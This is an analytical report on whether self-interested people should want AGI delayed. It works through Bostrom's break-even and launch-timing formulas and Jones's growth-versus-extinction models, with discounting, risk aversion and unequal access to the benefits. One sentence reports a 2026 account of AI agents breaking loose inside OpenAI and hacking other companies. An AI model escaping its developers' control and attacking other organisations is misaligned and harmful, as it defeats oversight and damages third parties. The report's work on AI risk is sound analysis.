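# Should self-interested people who think AI is dangerous want AGI delayed?

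## The question and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers expect it to kill everyone, others expect it to cure ageing and most diseases, and many think either could happen. Someone who cares mainly about their own life has a reason to want AGI delayed, because a later AGI may be safer, but also a reason to want it soon, because they won't benefit if they die before it arrives.

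In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim the figure is precise, and it reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He wants AI development paused now.

Suppose someone accepts his figure and also expects aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its developers or humanity intend, to end ageing. Their death risk, the probability that launching AGI kills them, is then 50%. Launch means full deployment, simplified to a single event on a single date. They also face background mortality, the yearly chance of dying from something other than AGI. Suppose this adds up to 10% over the next ten years.

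If AGI launches today, this person has a 50% chance of reaching the long life. Suppose it launches in ten years instead, and the person has a 90% chance of surviving until then. If safety research has by then cut the death risk from AGI to 30%, the chance of reaching the long life is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so waiting is better. If the risk has fallen only to 48%, the chance is 0.9 × 0.52, or about 47%, so launching now is better. Waiting improves the person's chances only if the risk falls below about 44%. This calculation leaves out the value of the ten ordinary years themselves, which slightly favours waiting. Even so, whether a 50% death risk justifies delay depends on how fast the risk is falling, how likely the person is to die first, and how good the long life would be. Someone who expects little from aligned AI has little reason to gamble on it at any date.

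In this report, AGI includes the superintelligence that many expect to follow it, because most of the hoped-for benefit and most of the danger come from superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that it would probably develop technologies to eliminate ageing and disease. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

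### Whose lives count

A self-interested actor judges outcomes only by how long and how well they themselves will live. This is easily confused with the person-affecting view, a moral view whose holders count the interests of all people who already exist and give no weight to creating future people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Someone with the person-affecting view counts all of those deaths as a reason against waiting, while a self-interested person counts only their own chance of being among them.

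The two can therefore differ on the same launch date. Bostrom's calculations start from the average person alive today, who has about 40 years left to live, and the results apply to the world's population as a whole. He says explicitly that the best date for one person may not be the best for another.

Critics sometimes treat the person-affecting view as selfishness. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader compared the view to the outlook of someone who does not want to die and is indifferent to killing others. Another replied that many people who devote their lives to doing good sincerely hold such views. The second reader is right, at least about the definition, because a person-affecting altruist would accept a higher risk of their own death to save enough strangers, while an egoist would not.

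The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. Because future people could vastly outnumber present ones, people who hold this view will usually care much more about whether humanity has a good future than about when AGI arrives. Catastrophe risk, the probability that AGI permanently ruins humanity's long-term prospects, therefore matters most on this view. It differs from the death risk because an AI could leave everyone alive and still make a bad future permanent.

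### Never, later, or finished and held back

People who want AGI "delayed" may want any of three things.

- **Never build it.** Nobody runs the death risk, and nobody gets the benefits. Everyone now alive dies on roughly the present schedule unless medicine finds another way.
- **Build it later.** Development slows or stops for a time, and researchers use the time to make the eventual system safer. They have to do this work on weaker systems, without access to the one that will matter.
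- **Finish it, then pause before launch.** Developers press on until they have a system capable of AGI, then hold it back while they study and test it.

The last two can lead to the same launch date. Six years of development with no pause and five years followed by a one-year pause both end in year six, and a self-interested person faces the same background risk of death on either path. But the two paths differ in how much the time improves safety. Bostrom argues that a month spent with the finished system improves safety more than a month spent before it exists, since researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Following it depends on someone being able to hold back a finished system with rivals close behind, when the system may be dangerous even before anyone deploys it.

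The difference between "never" and "later" is also not always clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. For a self-interested person, any delay longer than the rest of their life amounts to never, even if it is only a postponement from an impersonal point of view.

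### How the question developed

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) set out the conflict between speed and safety for technology in general, before most people took AGI seriously. It argues that utilitarians who count all future lives should put safety first whenever the two conflict. An advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of lives across the nearby universe, and every year of delay forfeits some of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Ten million years is one per cent of a billion, so Bostrom reckons that cutting the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

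He then considers a person-affecting view. His version also counts people who will come to exist, but he notes that this makes little practical difference, because large choices change who is born and so make hardly any particular future people better or worse off. If nobody now alive had a real chance of a vastly longer life, each person would lose about 40 years to extinction. Bostrom treats that loss as a very important concern, like poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that overrides all others. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs within current lifetimes below about 1%. Even a small chance of an enormously long and good life could be worth a great deal if extra years do not quickly lose their value.

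On those assumptions, it is not enough for humanity to survive. People now alive also have to live until the benefits arrive, which gives a person-affecting utilitarian a reason to favour speed. Bostrom wrote that such a person would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe that destroys the species, but he gave no method for doing so.

He made the point again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book's fourteenth chapter, the person-affecting perspective favours speed because people now alive are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them. In the same chapter, he considers faster progress in computer hardware probably bad from the impersonal perspective, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. *Superintelligence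 27* agrees that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, but adds that once another route to a much longer life looks reasonably likely, people who hold that perspective should become wary of catastrophe again.

By 2023, writers on internet forums were asking the question specifically about AGI and individuals. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a post from that year, gives a 55-year-old a choice between launching AGI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, and launching it in 70 years, with a 1% risk. If humanity survives, AGI probably cures ageing and gives people very happy lives. Launching today therefore offers an even chance of death or millennia of bliss, while waiting means another 15 to 50 years of ordinary life. The post says the gamble might make sense from a strictly selfish perspective, but calls it abhorrent from an "altruistic"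 one, meaning one that includes all future generations.

The example depends heavily on the 70-year delay. The 55-year-old would be 125 by then, so the 1% risk hardly helps them, and they are in effect choosing between AGI now and never. A five-year-old would be 75. If that child has a 70% chance of living that long, waiting offers about a 69% chance of the prize, against 50% today, so a self-interested five-year-old should wait. Adding up everyone alive probably still favours today, since the median person is a little over 30 and would have to reach 100. If the second date were only ten years away, with a risk of 20%, most 55-year-olds would also do better to wait. So the post shows that selfish and impersonal answers can differ, but it is weak evidence that selfish 55-year-olds should want AGI soon.

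One reader replied that the real divide is between longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, and everyone else. This is a fair correction to the post's labels, because a person who cares deeply about all eight billion people alive, and not at all about possible future ones, isn't an egoist but might still take the coin-flip.

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 with a paper devoted to the person-affecting side. This time he tried to calculate the balance, using models that compare launching now, later or never. He concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, though usually with a short pause before launch. In a reply to critics under the forum version, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, but saw it as one possible component of a more complex view.

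### Roulette and surgery

The 2026 paper opens with a dispute over analogies. Several writers had likened building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, so playing only adds danger. The odds are also the same tomorrow as today, so there is no reason to ask when to play. If AGI were like that, a self-interested person would never want it built.

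Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation may kill the patient, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, so the patient has to decide both whether and when to have the operation.

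The surgery analogy is closer to the real choice, because everyone has a condition that will eventually kill them. But it assumes that the operation works, meaning that aligned AI would end ageing or come close. It also makes the illness more urgent than it is for most people. Bostrom's patient has months to live, while his average person has four decades. A healthy 30-year-old is more like a patient with a slow disease whose surgeon is still learning the procedure. Such a patient has little reason to hurry, even with good reason to want the operation eventually.

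Another difference is consent, which the researcher Jan Kulveit raised in a comment on the paper. Surgeons ask for it, and Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom answered that one can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without saying who should make it. That answer is good enough for the question of what a self-interested person should want, but one launch would still affect everybody at once, including people who would have refused. Olle Häggström writes as one of those people in *Full Speed Ahead*. He is 58, close in age to the forum post's imagined gambler, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

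In late 2026, few people debating this question treat it as hypothetical. Irving thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. On 30 November, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) argued that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably cause a long AI winter. Five days later, in *Why I'm Scared About AI*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) compared the AI companies to people accelerating an unfinished aeroplane towards a canyon rim with everyone strapped inside, and said they should brake.

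## How much risk would be worth taking if the choice were now or never

In the simplest version of the choice, there is no waiting, and either AGI launches today or nobody ever builds it. Hardly anyone thinks these are the only options, but comparing them shows what a person stands to gain from AGI and how much risk to their present life they would accept for it.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom makes the comparison with four numbers. The first two are m₀, a person's background mortality, and m₁, their yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year can expect 40 more years. The other two, q₀ and q₁, are weights for how good a year of life is before and after AGI. Multiplying years by these weights gives quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs),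 which health economists use to compare treatments.

If AGI never launches, the person can expect q₀/m₀ QALYs. If it launches today with a death risk of x, they have a probability of 1 − x of surviving, and survivors can expect q₁/m₁. Those who die get nothing. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the risk of death at which launching now and never launching are equally good for the person. If the quality of life stays the same, the fraction is the old life expectancy divided by the new one.

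In Bostrom's main case, the old life expectancy is 40 years and the new one is 1,400. The second figure comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate for good, they would live 1,400 years on average. Forty divided by 1,400 is about 3%, so the break-even risk is 97%.

Smaller benefits justify much less risk. If AGI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves untreatable, a person would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk is 33%. If AGI makes life neither longer nor better, the break-even risk is 0%. Better quality of life can make up for a smaller gain in years. If each of the 60 years is twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk rises from 33% to 67%, and if each is ten times as good, it rises to 93%.

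One reader of the forum version complained that 1,400 years was an arbitrary choice, and that a million or a billion would have worked just as well. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. He wanted to show that AGI could raise life expectancy even at high levels of risk, because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. He told another reader that it would be highly misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk "acceptable".

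His caution is justified. Someone who launches AGI at a 97% death risk will almost certainly die that day, and their life expectancy is 42 years only because they have a 3% chance of living for 1,400. Most people would rather keep the 40 years they would have without AGI. They may care less about the distant future than about the next few decades, or they may doubt that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Both reasons lower the break-even risk, but by very different amounts.

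### When later years count for less

Economists represent impatience with a discount rate. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life 23 years away counts half as much as this year, and one a century away counts about a twentieth as much. The discount rate is separate from the chance of dying before then, which the mortality rates already cover.

Including discounting means adding the 3% discount rate to both mortality rates. The 40 ordinary years are then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 present years, and the 1,400 years are worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who discounted at this rate, accepted Irving's figure of about 50% and expected no improvement in the quality of life would prefer that nobody ever built AGI.

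Discounting at 3% also makes the exact length of the long life almost irrelevant. Even a person who would never die could expect the equivalent of only 33.3 present years, which gives a break-even risk of 45%. The reader who suggested a billion years instead of 1,400 was right about the simplest model, but the change matters little at this discount rate.

A self-interested person who values a healthy year at 80 as much as a healthy year at 40 should use a discount rate of zero. But many people care more about the near future, and even a rate of 1.5% lowers the break-even risk to 61%.

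If life after AGI is also twice as good, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate rises from 44% to 72%. The improvement starts immediately, so discounting does little to reduce its value.

The other reason to refuse the gamble is risk aversion over the length and quality of life as a whole. Bostrom models this by raising a person's total discounted QALYs to the power 1 − γ, where a larger γ means additional years lose value faster. His middle value for γ is 0.26, based on studies of how people value different lengths of life. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even risk is 1 − (18.2/65.1)^0.74, or 61%. An alternative formula that Bostrom uses as a check gives about 69%.

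The table applies these assumptions at different discount rates, always comparing 40 years with 1,400.

| Yearly discount rate | Same quality of life | Life twice as good | Twice as good, with risk aversion (γ = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 61% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 55% |

Discounting makes the biggest difference, while risk aversion of γ = 0.26 makes surprisingly little. But many people may be more risk-averse than that. Bostrom says few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. A person with γ = 0.26 and no discount rate would also refuse it, but would accept if the chance of death were 39%.

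Readers can estimate their own γ by asking what is the highest risk of immediate death they would accept to double their remaining years. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a γ of about 0.85. Even with no discounting, their break-even risk for 1,400 years is about 42% instead of 97%. Such a person isn't being unreasonable, since they value the years they already expect to have much more than the years that might come after.

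If γ reaches 1, immediate death is infinitely bad in the formula, so no benefit could justify any risk of it. People who drive a car or cross a road for pleasure accept some risk of death, so their γ must be below 1.

### The chance of sharing in the benefits

We have assumed so far that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life. Several people doubted this in the comments on Bostrom's paper. One said that the rich might keep the treatments to themselves, some countries might go without, or therapies might take a long time to spread. The same reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live to 1,400, and asked whether the rest of humanity should still "risk it all".

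To include this worry in the formula, let s be the chance that a person who survives the launch also shares in the longer life, and suppose those who miss out keep their 40 years. Life expectancy after a safe launch is then 1,400 × s + 40 × (1 − s).

- If s is 50%, life expectancy is 720 years and the break-even risk is 94%.
- If s is 10%, life expectancy is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77%.
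- If s is 1%, life expectancy is about 54 years and the break-even risk is 25%.

If only 3,000 people out of eight billion benefit, average life expectancy rises by a few hours, and the break-even risk for a randomly chosen person is about 1 in 80,000. So the objection succeeds if as few people benefit as the reader imagined. It is much weaker if ordinary people have even a modest chance of treatment, because a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years of life is still worth a lot.

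But that reassurance depends on counting all 1,400 years at full value. With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and γ = 0.26, the break-even risk is 61% for someone certain to share in the benefits. If those who miss out get neither the extra years nor the better quality of life, it falls to 44% when s is 50%, to 14% when s is 10%, and to less than 2% when s is 1%. The chance of being left out is therefore one of the most important numbers in the calculation for someone who discounts the future.

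A slow rollout lowers the break-even risk less than permanent exclusion does. Suppose the treatments take 20 years to reach a person whose yearly chance of dying is 2.5%. They have a 61% chance of living that long. Without discounting, their break-even risk drops only from 97% to 95%. The delay matters more at a 3% discount rate. If life after treatment is twice as good, a 20-year wait then lowers the break-even risk from 72% to 46%.

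People who miss out on the long life may get more or less than 40 years. If AGI takes away their livelihoods or political power and shortens their lives to 30 years, a 1% chance of the long life justifies a risk of only about 8%, rather than 25%. If cheaper medical advances give them 60 years, the same 1% chance justifies a risk of about 46%. For an ordinary person, the most important question may be how well people outside the elite would live, rather than whether the elite would live for centuries.

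Bostrom's models give the longer life to everyone. He notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part directly in a successful launch might make disproportionate profits, but he does not analyze these differences. A self-interested person should account for their own chance of sharing in the benefits, so a billionaire and a subsistence farmer who agree on the risk of death could still have good reason to disagree about launching.

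### What wealth alone would justify

AGI might also make people very rich without making them live longer. In a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much risk that would justify. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024.

In the simplest model, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones chose 10% as a generous estimate of the growth from AI and says he made up the 1%. To simplify the math, he assumes all the growth and danger arrive at once, so the only decision is how many years' worth to take.

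The risk worth taking depends on how much people value a year of life relative to a year's consumption. In the United States, economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is roughly 6. If another year of AI offers 10% more consumption at a 1% risk of losing everything, Jones shows that the risk is worth taking until the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

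How quickly the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast the benefit of additional consumption declines. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The total risk of extinction over those 40 years is about 33%, which a society with these preferences would accept in exchange for the 55-fold rise in living standards.

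This result is fragile even within its own framework. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio for Americans is already 6, so they shouldn't turn the AI on at all.

People become far more cautious if utility curves more sharply. Jones measures this curvature with γ, which applies to consumption within a year, unlike Bostrom's γ, which applies to a whole life. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. With γ = 2, society should run the AI for only four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk for a 57% rise in consumption. With γ = 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2%.

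This is because well-being in any one year then has a ceiling. Suppose death counts as 0 and a year of life at today's average American consumption counts as 6. If γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year only to 7, and the first few doublings of consumption would provide most of that gain.

Jones's second model is closer to the now-or-never choice. Society either adopts AI permanently, facing a single extinction risk on the first day, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which economists call a singularity. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. In the columns with halved mortality, life expectancy doubles to 200 years.

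| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption at γ = 2 is easy to reconstruct. If people's utility would otherwise stay at today's level of 6 out of a possible 7, they should accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But in Jones's model, ordinary growth provides half of the possible gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%.

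These calculations are for a social planner who cares about everyone, but most of them also apply to a self-interested person. In the first model, population size cancels out. In the second, a person who discounts their own future at 1% a year gets the same numbers as the planner. Jones points out that from an individual's standpoint, a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since both mean a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the two are very different, and that this could justify more caution.

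One of his results doesn't apply to self-interested people. When he lets births offset the discount rate until it becomes slightly negative, which gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk with halved mortality rises above 90% even for γ = 3. A self-interested person gains nothing from other people's births, and would reach the same figure only by caring more about their later years than their earlier ones.

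### Why extra years are worth more than extra money

Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones said he was surprised that halving mortality raised the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

Money can improve the years a person already has, but only up to a limit, while a longer life adds whole new years. On the scale above, with γ = 2, infinite wealth adds 1 to a year that was already worth 6, while one more year at today's standard of living adds 6. An extra year of ordinary life is therefore worth as much as raising six existing years to infinite wealth. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", because people gain years in one case and lose them in the other.

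The 25% comes from the break-even formula. At a 1% discount rate, cutting yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5% raises the value of a person's remaining life from 50 present years to about 67. Fifty is 75% of 67, so the break-even risk is 25% even if people become no richer. With no discounting it would be 50%, because life expectancy doubles.

However, extra years avoid diminishing returns only if a person values each of them independently. In Jones's model, the 150th year of life is worth as much as the 50th, apart from discounting. Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion drops that assumption. With his γ of 0.26, the maximum acceptable risk falls from 25% to about 19%. For someone who would accept at most a 10% risk to double their remaining lifespan, it falls to 4%, close to what Jones found for growth alone. The studies Bostrom cites suggest that for most people the value of additional years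 declines slowly. But no one has lived for centuries, so applying those studies to 1,400 years is a guess.

Jones's results also cast some doubt on how much better life after AGI could be. Bostrom's examples make it two or ten times as good, but if γ is 2, even infinite consumption would improve a year by only a sixth. In Bostrom's model with a 3% discount rate and no risk aversion, that smaller improvement lowers the break-even risk from 72% to 52%. Even with logarithmic utility, doubling the value of a year takes about a 400-fold increase in consumption. For life after AGI to be twice as good, most of the improvement would have to come from better health, new abilities, relationships or experiences that no one can buy today.

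Tom Houlden's "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work, reports an argument from the economist Philip Trammell. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't buy modern medicine, so the ceiling on well-being may rise as people invent new things. AGI could raise it a great deal. But the value of a good outcome would then depend on inventions that nobody can yet describe, and a cautious person may not want to stake their life on them.

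### Growth without AI

Jones's first model assumes that the economy stops growing once society switches the AI off. Houlden's extension corrects this by letting consumption grow by 2% a year without AI, and it spreads the extinction risk over the years in which the AI runs. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk worth accepting falls from about 31% to about 14%. If utility is more sharply curved, society should not run the AI at all under Houlden's extension.

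People who will become richer through ordinary growth anyway have less reason to gamble on AI making them rich sooner. This lowers the risk worth taking, but by less if AI produces growth of 30% a year, because ordinary growth is then a poor substitute.

Houlden also considers a pause during which safety work lowers the yearly risk. A six-month pause that cuts the risk by 5% or 10% of its original level is worthwhile only if utility is close to logarithmic, and the 5% cut also requires a low discount rate. In his other cases, the lost growth outweighs the added safety. He then looked for the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code for those results. In a corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in some additional cases. The calculations concern growth, so they have little bearing on someone who hopes mainly for a longer life.

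Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety work. He writes that it may be best to delay AI while the risk is still falling, and to compare costs and benefits as he does once it can fall no further. He has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, dated 2025 and listed in his lecture slides from that year, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025).

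### Rich and poor

Jones expects people in poor countries, and people on low incomes in rich ones, to accept more risk for the same growth, because an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person. In the SIEPR article he adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person.

Bostrom likewise thinks that poor or miserable people should usually prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. But this holds only if they share in the gains. Poor people would benefit most from a given amount of money, but they may be the least likely to receive life-extending treatment. A poor person with a 1% chance of treatment could reasonably want AGI less than a comfortable person who is sure to be treated, unless the poor person expected to share in the economic benefits.

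### People who feel they have lived long enough

Some people think that a full human life lasts about 70 years and that further years add little, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which concerns whether someone has had their fair share of years compared with others. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would become 500 years, but a full cup would still be about 70.

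Giving no weight to years after age 70 can greatly lower the break-even risk. Take a 30-year-old who, without AGI, can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, because some people die young, and another ten years after that. Suppose AGI would secure all 40 years and many centuries more. The person would then gain only three years that count, so the break-even risk is about 8%. If AGI also made life twice as good, the break-even risk would be about 54%.

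A less strict version makes much less difference. If each year after 70 counts for a tenth of an earlier year, the 30-year-old's break-even risk is still about 78% without discounting or any improvement in quality of life, because the 1,360 later years count as much as 136 earlier ones. The break-even risk is low only if the person values the later years at almost nothing or also discounts them heavily.

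The strict version is hard to believe because it implies that a healthy 75-year-old would lose nothing by dying tonight, and very few healthy 75-year-olds think that about themselves. Bostrom plausibly attributes its appeal to the conditions of old age, which now often include illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of friends. People who say that 70 or 80 years are enough may be rejecting those conditions rather than the additional time. If a treatment restored youthful health, and friends and family lived longer too, he sees no reason why a year should be worth less just because the person was born more than 70 years ago.

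He supports this with a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. The researchers asked how much of a remaining year the patients would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time. Patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less.

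The study is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 has little value to those living it, but much weaker evidence about the value of a 300th year. It also casts doubt on Bostrom's assumption that quality of life would double. If a sick 80-year-old would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health, a year in their current health is worth at least eleven-twelfths of a healthy year to them. By that measure, excellent health would improve their year by at most about 9%.

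Other people don't want a radically longer life at any age. One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that only a minority would eagerly accept the chance to live 200 or 1,000 years, and that most people regard the wish as a neurotic desire of the selfish super-rich. Another said many people, religious or not, see the pursuit of immortality as hubris and might find such a changed society almost as bad as the end of humanity.

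For these people, the formula has to start from what they want. Someone who wants only a normal lifespan but would welcome better health and more comfort has a break-even risk of 50% if AGI would make their 40 years twice as good, and 14% if it would improve them by a sixth. Someone who expects no improvement should accept no risk. Someone who thinks they would be less happy in a world with AGI has a break-even risk below zero, because they would be better off without AGI even if it were perfectly safe.

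Healthy people who say today that 80 years are enough might be wrong about what they will want later. Nobody has to choose all 1,400 years at once, and at 80 they may still want one more year. They could also refuse treatment, so having the option does them little harm. Tsevat's study of patients gives some reason to expect people to value their later years more than others predict. But refusing treatment wouldn't let anyone opt out of a transformed society. When another reader objected that people may want to live in a world they understand, Bostrom replied that AI could provide better explanations and perhaps improve people's ability to think, and that most people already rely on technology they don't understand. That may reassure someone who fears confusion, but it doesn't give someone who likes the present world a reason to risk their life to change it.

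## How long it pays to wait for safer AI

Someone who would rather have AGI today than never may still do better by waiting, if the wait makes AGI much safer. To work out how long they should wait, Bostrom extends his now-or-never comparison by letting people choose the launch date and assuming that the risk of dying from AGI falls the longer they wait.

### The best launch date

Let p₀ be the death risk if AGI launches today. Bostrom assumes that each year of further work removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. This fraction is the safety progress rate. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year, 40.5% after two and about 17% after ten. As a continuous decline, the death risk at time t is:

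p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Here r is −ln(1 − safety progress rate), or about 0.105 for progress of 10% a year. People also die while they wait. As before, they have a yearly chance m₀ of 2.5% of dying before AGI, and a chance m₁ of about 0.07% after a successful launch. If AGI launches at time t, a person can expect to live this many more years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

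The first term counts the ordinary years before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance of surviving it, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting pays for as long as E(t) is rising. Its slope has the same sign as m₁ − m₀(1 − p) + rp, where p is the death risk at that moment, and this reaches zero when p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). That value is the launch threshold, the death risk below which further waiting no longer pays. The best date is the moment when the falling risk reaches it:

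t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below the threshold, the logarithm is negative and the best date is today.

If the risk is 20% and progress is 10% a year, the expression in square brackets is 0.0261/0.0243, or 1.074. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which is the launch threshold for this rate of progress. If the risk starts at 50%, the threshold is the same but takes 9.4 years to reach.

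The launch date matters much more to the person who starts at 50% than to the one who starts at 20%. The person at 20% can expect 1,120 years from launching today, 1,121 from launching at the best moment, and 1,094 from waiting five years, so the date makes little difference to them. The person at 50% can expect 700 years from launching today but about 910 from waiting 9.4 years. Waiting 20 years would still give them about 813, so launching today is a worse error for them than waiting a decade too long.

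### When one more year is worth it

The same calculation gives a simple yearly rule. Another year of waiting pays if, during that year, the death risk falls by more than:

m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The first part is the loss from waiting. A person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, but they lose the long life by dying only if they would have survived the launch, so the 2.5% is multiplied by 1 − p. The second part is a small gain from the ordinary year they live in the meantime, which is worth one year out of 1,400.

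- At a death risk of 10%, another year pays if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points.
- At 50%, it has to lower the risk by more than 1.2 points.
- At 90%, 0.2 points is enough.

A high estimate of the risk makes delay easier to justify, but it doesn't justify delay by itself. Someone who accepts Geoffrey Irving's figure of about 50% should wait if they expect a year of work to lower the risk to 48%, but not if they expect it to lower the risk only to 49.5%. If nothing reduced the risk, the only choice would be between launching now and never launching. The launch threshold would then equal the break-even risk, and a person with no discount rate would prefer to launch today even at a 95% risk.

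A person's estimate of the risk isn't enough to tell whether they should want a delay, because the reason for that estimate can also affect how quickly they expect safety to improve. A person may put the risk at 80% because they think nobody understands how to align a superintelligence and current research isn't helping. If they expect progress to remove only 0.1% of the risk a year, waiting lowers it by 0.08 points a year, well short of the 0.4 points needed to make waiting worthwhile. A person who puts the risk at 80% because developers are rushing, and expects careful work to remove a tenth of it each year, lowers their risk by eight points in the first year and should wait almost 14 years.

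The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. At a starting risk of 50%, progress below about 2.3% a year doesn't make up for the deaths during the wait, so launching immediately is best. The best delay is longest, at roughly 9.6 years, when progress is about 8% a year. Faster progress shortens it, to 3.9 years at 50% a year and 1.7 years at 90%, because the safety work is finished sooner. Someone who becomes more optimistic about safety research could therefore want either a longer or a shorter delay, depending on how pessimistic they were before.

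Someone who should wait 9.4 years now under Bostrom's model should wait 8.4 years a year from now, because the risk will be lower by then. One of Bostrom's readers worried that the launch would never come, arguing that if the best delay is three years today, it will still be three years when people run the model again next year. That would happen if progress kept falling short. A person who expects the risk to fall by 10% every year, but sees no fall, would get a wait of 9.4 years each time and put off the launch indefinitely.

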